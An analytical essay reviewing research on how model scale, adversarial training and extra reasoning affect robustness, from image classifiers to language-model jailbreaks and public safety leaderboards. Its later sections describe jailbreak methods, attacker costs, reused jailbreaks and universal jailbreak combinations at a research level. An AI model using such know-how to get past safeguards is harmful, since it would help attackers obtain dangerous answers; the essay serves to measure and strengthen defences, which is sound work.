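A better argument for scale uses "robust" in the same sense throughout. Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack, and raises it more with larger models and datasets, so scale helps against attackers when developers also train against attacks. This argument doesn't rely on evidence about natural shift, and researchers can test it directly.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the model size, the strength of the training attacks and other settings. They then took the best AutoAttack result at each level of training compute and fitted

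$$\text{robust accuracy}=C\times(\text{compute})^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.01. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}\approx1.023$, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much compute.

That calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast because it assumes training methods stay the same. At this rate, compute alone can't have produced most of the progress on CIFAR-10 from 44% in 2017 to 71% in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that scaling worked better when they added a million pictures made by an image generator. Model size then mattered more and the choice of training loss mattered less.

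Their fit is fairly loose, with an $r^2$ of 0.76, and details of the training setup had a large effect. They tried to reproduce a published model with 63.58% robust accuracy and got 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. By their formula, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise robust accuracy by less than this 3.7-point shortfall.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more synthetic data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. With perfect synthetic pictures, their formula for the loss is

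$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. (The loss mixes performance on clean and attacked pictures, so the researchers convert it into robust accuracy in a separate step.)

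The formula helped them train better models. It implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with 79 million weights and more data used the same compute and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, almost a percentage point higher. Their best model, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

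So scale does help with adversarial training, provided that the data grow with the model. But the predicted gains are slow and stop near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take around $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their best model used more than $10^{21}$, so matching people could take hundreds of millions of times more computation.

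The plateau at 90% may come partly from the test. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and when an attacker changes the pixels in one by up to 8/255 to fool a robust network, the picture sometimes no longer looks like the original object. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model got wrong. Based on their answers, the researchers judged 727 invalid because the object had become unclear or the picture now seemed to show something else.

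Assuming people would have classified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. But this estimate is based on only three people, all from the same team. It also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because the attack searched for changes that fool the network, not people. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

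Results beyond CIFAR-10 are similar but less consistent. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models generally had higher robust accuracy on ImageNet after adversarial training. The certified accuracy of the networks built by Hu and colleagues also rose with width, but the CLIP models that Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tuned against attacks showed no steady gain with size.

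### Both kinds of robustness in a search engine

*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of robustness on the same family of models. In dense retrieval, a network turns a search query and every document into lists of numbers, and the system ranks the documents by how well their lists match the query's. The researchers used versions of BERT and a similar Chinese model. The English models had between half a million and about 82 million weights, and the training sets had between 30,000 and 480,000 pairs of queries and matching passages.

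For distribution shift, they trained the English models on ordinary web searches and tested them on BEIR, a collection of 18 datasets covering other search tasks. The loss followed

$$L=\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\mu}+\delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $M$, $\mu$ and $\delta$ are fitted constants. A formula of the same shape described the effect of training data, with an $r^2$ of 0.998 for the English models and 0.996 for the Chinese ones.

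To test attacks, Liu and colleagues picked nine low-ranked documents for each of 1,000 queries. The attack replaced important words in these documents with synonyms to push them up the ranking. Larger models and models trained on more data still tended to do better, but the results fluctuated too much for any scaling law to fit. After adversarial training, performance under attack improved at every size and became much more regular, with an $r^2$ of 0.908 for model size and 0.995 for data. They suggest that ordinary models respond erratically because they were not trained on such inputs.

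Their abstract nevertheless states that both kinds of robustness follow a scaling law, without mentioning adversarial training, a condition that appears only in the introduction and the results. The rough improvement without adversarial training is some evidence that scale alone helps a little, at least for small models facing synonym swaps. The study used no other attack, so it is unclear whether scale alone would help against others.

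The fitted constants may also be unreliable. For the largest model on 480,000 training pairs, the formula for model size gives a loss under attack of about 0.22 and the formula for data gives about 0.09, although the two should roughly agree. The difference between noisy and regular results doesn't depend on these constants, but long extrapolations do. Liu and colleagues use their scaling laws to estimate the performance of a model with 175 billion weights, about 2,000 times larger than any they trained.

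Liu and colleagues found that robustness depended more on the amount of training data than on model size, the reverse of what Zimmerli and colleagues found for images. This comparison is hard to interpret because the second half of Liu and colleagues' study averages performance on BEIR and under attack into a single robustness score. A training method could raise that score by improving performance on unfamiliar searches, even if it made the system easier to attack.

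## Average failure rates and determined attackers in language models

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check users' messages and the model's answers. To test these safeguards, researchers send jailbreaks and count how many get a harmful answer. The result is usually an average over attempts, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

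### What a low failure rate means for someone who keeps trying

According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with reports on 78 models, a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra within one attempt. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

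$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.014$ and $n=100$, this is $1-0.986^{100}$, or about 76%. The table gives the same calculation for two other models in the chemical-weapons test and for an invented model with a much lower rate.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 2.3% (GPT-6.2 Sol) | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
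| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (invented) | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 attempts below 1%, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 attempts. Checking that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test attempts with no failures.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, and this can push the 76% either way. It is too high if the 1.4% is an average over requests that differ a lot. Suppose that 5% of requests get through 28% of the time and the other 95% never do. The average is still 1.4%, but someone who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request succeeds only about 5% of the time. More generally, if $P$ is a success rate that varies from request to request, then

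$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-P)^n\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[P]\big)^n,$$

so variation of this kind can only lower the figure.

Getting caught lowers it too. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that attackers who keep trying may make enough noise for security staff to notice them. If each failed attempt carried a 5% risk of a permanent ban, an attacker with a 1.4% chance per attempt would succeed before the ban only about 22% of the time. (This assumes that the attacker can't simply open another account.)

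The figure is too low if attackers learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 1.4% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.9%. Attackers can also reuse what has worked before. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the average success rate of all jailbreaks was irrelevant for anyone who had read about that one.

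Gray Swan's public competitions show that real attempts are far from independent. In a November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of about 1,260 per person, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent that many would be practically certain to succeed, but only 1,179 people (26%) did, with an average of 133 breaks each.

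Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, and some people are surely much better at this than others. These explanations can't be told apart from the totals alone. The models also differed widely, with break rates from 0.3% to 11.4%. So 2.8% is a poor estimate of the success rate for either a casual user or an expert.

Repeated tries matter even without an attacker. A user may need a model to be consistent, meaning that it answers a question correctly on every try, however the question is worded. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, five answers will all be right only about 86% of the time.

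Consistency differs from both accuracy under shift and robust accuracy. Like the stricter video tests, it measures the worst result from several ordinary tries, but those tries aren't chosen to make the model fail. A model could give the same correct answer to every variant of an easy question and still be jailbroken.

### Model size with and without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on whether larger language models resist attack better. It uses Pythia, a family of ten research models trained on the same text, and Qwen2.5, a more modern family. The largest Pythia model has about 12 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 models tested range from 0.5 to 14 billion.

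Most of the tests use classification because it makes clear whether an attack has worked. Models were fine-tuned for six classification tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, two tasks based on people's judgements of which answers are more helpful or less harmful, checking whether two passwords match, and identifying the longer of two words. A seventh, generative task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests.

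Even the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million weights, classified 98% of emails correctly before any attack. But on the generative task, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 56% of harmful requests before any attack, while the largest refused 98%. Howe and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model had handled the same input correctly beforehand. They also searched for a separate attack on each input, whereas the Safetywashing correlations were based on stored jailbreaks.

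Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made attacks more successful. Size made no difference in the word-length task. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

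Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already had safety training, since larger models learned more from each example in the researchers' own adversarial training experiments.

Each round of that training consisted of attacking the current version of a model, adding 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and training the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall. The larger models kept any initial advantage but didn't extend it.

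The protection depended on where the attack added its text. During training, the attacks added text to the end of an email. When the researchers inserted it slightly earlier instead, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text went at the beginning, no model reliably kept its resistance, whatever its size.

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. Let $D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on spam. On logarithmic axes, their trend lines are straight, which corresponds to

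$$A=k\,D^{s},$$

where $k$ and $s$ depend on the model. If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker has to multiply $A$ by $2^s$ to keep the same success rate. The exponent was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker always needed less than a doubling. With an invented exponent of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more compute. Against types of attack that the model had not trained on, the exponent was even worse for the defender.

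However, larger models took more compute to attack when the same amount had been used to defend them. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This forecast is for models much larger than the 12 billion weights tested, and it assumes that attackers don't find better methods. But the study tested only one defence, adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues note that more efficient ways of finding attacks to train on, or filters added around the model, might shift the balance toward defenders.

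### The cost of a successful attack

A success rate after a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how much work the attempts took. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the average compute, in teraflops (trillions of calculations), that an attacker has used by the time an attack has worked on half of a set of harmful requests. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model under GCG, which uses the model's gradients, and under an attack that uses fixed templates and needs much less compute. Success rates are after ten steps.

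| Model size | GCG, compute | GCG, success | Templates, compute | Templates, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute required for GCG rose 20-fold, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to it. The fall in its success rate from 99% to 73% supports this, but the 20-fold figure exaggerates the effect. The compute needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its size, and the largest model here is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so most of the increase comes from running a bigger model.

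An attacker with a choice would also use the templates. The compute needed for the least demanding attack in the table rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 teraflops, and that attack still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model. Greatly increasing the compute needed for one attack adds little security if another effective attack still requires little compute.

Training made a large difference even when size stayed the same. Tulu 3 is a family of 8-billion-weight models published at several stages of training. The template attack's success rate fell from 100% on the original model to 50% after fine-tuning on example conversations, then rose to 67% after training on human preferences and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later stages rewarded things other than safety and partly undid the earlier safety training.

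Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B reduced the success rate of an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's success rate from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training's use of natural-language prompts, which look nothing like the strings GCG produces.

All these figures are for at most ten steps and models of up to 8 billion weights. The attacks also weren't adapted to get around particular defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The original reports on those defences had given attack success rates near zero.

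Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show how much measured robustness depends on the attacker's budget. They studied reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training so that developers can reinforce the good ones. An attack edits a bad answer until the reward model scores it above a good one. The researchers allowed up to 512 rounds of editing because they found that smaller budgets made the models look more robust than they were.

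With this budget, three kinds of editing fooled an ordinary reward model with 3 billion weights 93%, 95% and 99% of the time. Adversarial training that combined several methods lowered the first two figures to 63% and 65%, but the third only to 97%. The training also slowed the attacks, raising the average number of rounds from 98 to 276, 94 to 272 and 49 to 83, with failed attacks counted as 512. Someone who looked only at the third success rate would conclude that the training had achieved nothing, while a test limited to 50 rounds might have made the trained model look fairly safe.

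Slowing an attacker down can be useful in practice. Training a chat model against a reward model pushes the chat model toward whatever scores well, including bad answers that exploit the reward model's errors. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred answers from a chat model trained with the more robust reward model 46% of the time and answers from one trained with the ordinary reward model 40% of the time, with the rest ties. Both reward models had 8 billion weights, but the direct attacks covered only the 3-billion version, so the study doesn't show whether larger reward models are harder to fool.

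### More reasoning at answer time

Some of the best evidence that general ability protects against attack comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can let such a model reason for longer without retraining it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced the success of many text attacks, in several cases to almost zero. In one setup, they told the model to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. More reasoning helped the model follow the instruction, much as it helps with mathematics.

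This result matters because the extra reasoning wasn't designed to counter any particular attack. It comes close to fulfilling the hope that a model that reasons better will also be harder to fool. But the benefit was much smaller for images. On a set of altered pictures, the longest reasoning reduced attack success against a vision version of OpenAI's o1 from 46% to 39%.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose as an explanation that a model can reason its way to following an instruction only if it understands the input well enough to follow instructions at all, and that a strong attack can prevent that understanding. They therefore predicted that extra reasoning would help most in models already trained on similar attacks, which they call the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH).

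In the test, five models that can process images each classified 200 altered images, with and without written reasoning. Three were LLaVA models: one had no adversarial training, one used an image encoder made robust with FARE, and the third, Delta2, was trained against attacks throughout. The other two models were far larger but had no special protection.

| Model | Unaltered pictures, without → with reasoning | Altered pictures, without → with reasoning |
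|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| LLaVA, Delta2 version | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion weights | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |

On the altered pictures, reasoning gave a statistically significant gain only for the two models with adversarial training. The large models chose from 1,000 possible answers and the LLaVA models from 30, so their accuracies aren't comparable. Still, size clearly didn't make up for the lack of adversarial training.

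This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears. The test used 200 pictures, so the difference between a gain of 6.5 points for ordinary LLaVA and 9.5 points with FARE is only six pictures. The test was also static, because other researchers had computed the altered pictures in advance on different models.

A second experiment, which did search for attacks against the models themselves, gave a clearer result. In place of reasoning, the researchers added an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal and repeated it up to five times, which also makes the model do more computation. At a budget of 64/255 per pixel value, this raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the Delta2 version from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA.

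That budget allows changes that anyone can see. Some successful attacks on the Delta2 version made a football in the picture actually look like a cube, so the model's wrong answer was partly reasonable. At 16/255, PGD didn't fool the Delta2 version within 100 steps. At this smaller budget, the instruction also helped the FARE version, raising the average from 19 steps to 27.

McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested small models and that adversarial training can reduce performance on ordinary inputs. They also cite evidence that longer reasoning can create new risks when attackers can read it or when a model acts on its own. Their results suggest that extra reasoning helps when added to adversarial training but, at least for pictures, is a poor substitute for it.

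### What the public measures record

Gray Swan, Artificial Analysis and FAR.AI all publish comparisons of how well current models' safeguards work, but they don't measure the same thing.

Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds against each of 54 models. The attacks come from public competitions, where people adapt them to the models they are facing. Gray Swan then runs its benchmarks on each new release and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. A new model therefore faces attacks that people mostly developed against other models. This makes the comparison fair, but a low rate doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who had spent a week on it.

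Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. One of the index's five tests checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The company says later versions will include more sophisticated techniques, so for now the index is closer to an average over known attacks than to a search for attacks that succeed.

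The index also doesn't test all models in the same configuration. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but a difference in scores may come from the filters rather than the models.

FAR.AI tries to measure what an attacker would have to pay. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. In July 2026, they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts on four leading models, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more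 than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The random and expert columns show that an average failure rate can be a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker will succeed. A random combination had a 1.8% chance of being universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while an expert's combination had a 46% chance. For Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%. The experts had not tailored their combinations to a particular model.

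FAR.AI's measure and Gray Swan's can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks are each tried on the same 100 requests, and 1.4% of the attempts succeed. If 14 of the jailbreaks work on every request and the rest never work, an attacker who finds one of the 14 can get any answer they want, and FAR.AI's method would probably find one too. If instead every jailbreak works on one or two requests, none is universal. Gray Swan's kind of measure would give 1.4% in both cases.

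FAR.AI's announcement states that the two strongest models withstood every attack in the test, but the table shows only that no jailbreak passed the 75% mark. Timm and colleagues write that expert guidance raised the average success rate for every model, which suggests that some individual requests did get through. A search of 1,000 random combinations found no universal jailbreak, but the true share could still be about 0.3%.

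Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its responses. Their method tries many prepared attacks and keeps the ones that work. This goes beyond a simple average, but it doesn't use failures to improve later attacks. The $14,000 is therefore a lower limit on the cost of this one method, and someone using an adaptive attack might pay more or less. The researchers describe their standard as a minimum that doesn't guarantee a secure model.

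### Capability or dedicated safeguards

FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, such as input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning. Alternatively, the better-protected models may be more capable and recognise harmful requests more reliably.

Several comparisons favour FAR.AI's explanation. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, reported in July that the average performance of the latest flagship models was between about 38% and 53%, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. If capability largely determined security, models with such similar performance shouldn't differ so much in security. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that low-skill attackers could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the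 area.

Newer versions from the same developer don't always do better either. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Timm and colleagues found at least as many on the newer model as on the older one. The developer may have improved its biological safeguards specifically, since a general gain in capability would more likely have helped in all five areas.

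But one month after the July figures, F5 (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 entered its rankings at the top for both security and capability, while Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom for security. A result like Claude Fable 5's fits either explanation. The developers with the most capable models may also have the most money for safeguards and the most reason to spend it. They can also use their best models to build the filters, in which case capability would help indirectly.

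The public data can't separate these effects, because each developer's models come with that developer's own safeguards. FAR.AI's main comparison has only four models, each from a different company. A better test would compare the same model with and without its filters, or put identical safeguards on models of several sizes. Experiments by Howe et al. and Ehghaghi et al. come closest to the second design. In both, training changed the results at least as much as size did, but the models had no filters and were much smaller than those on the public leaderboards.
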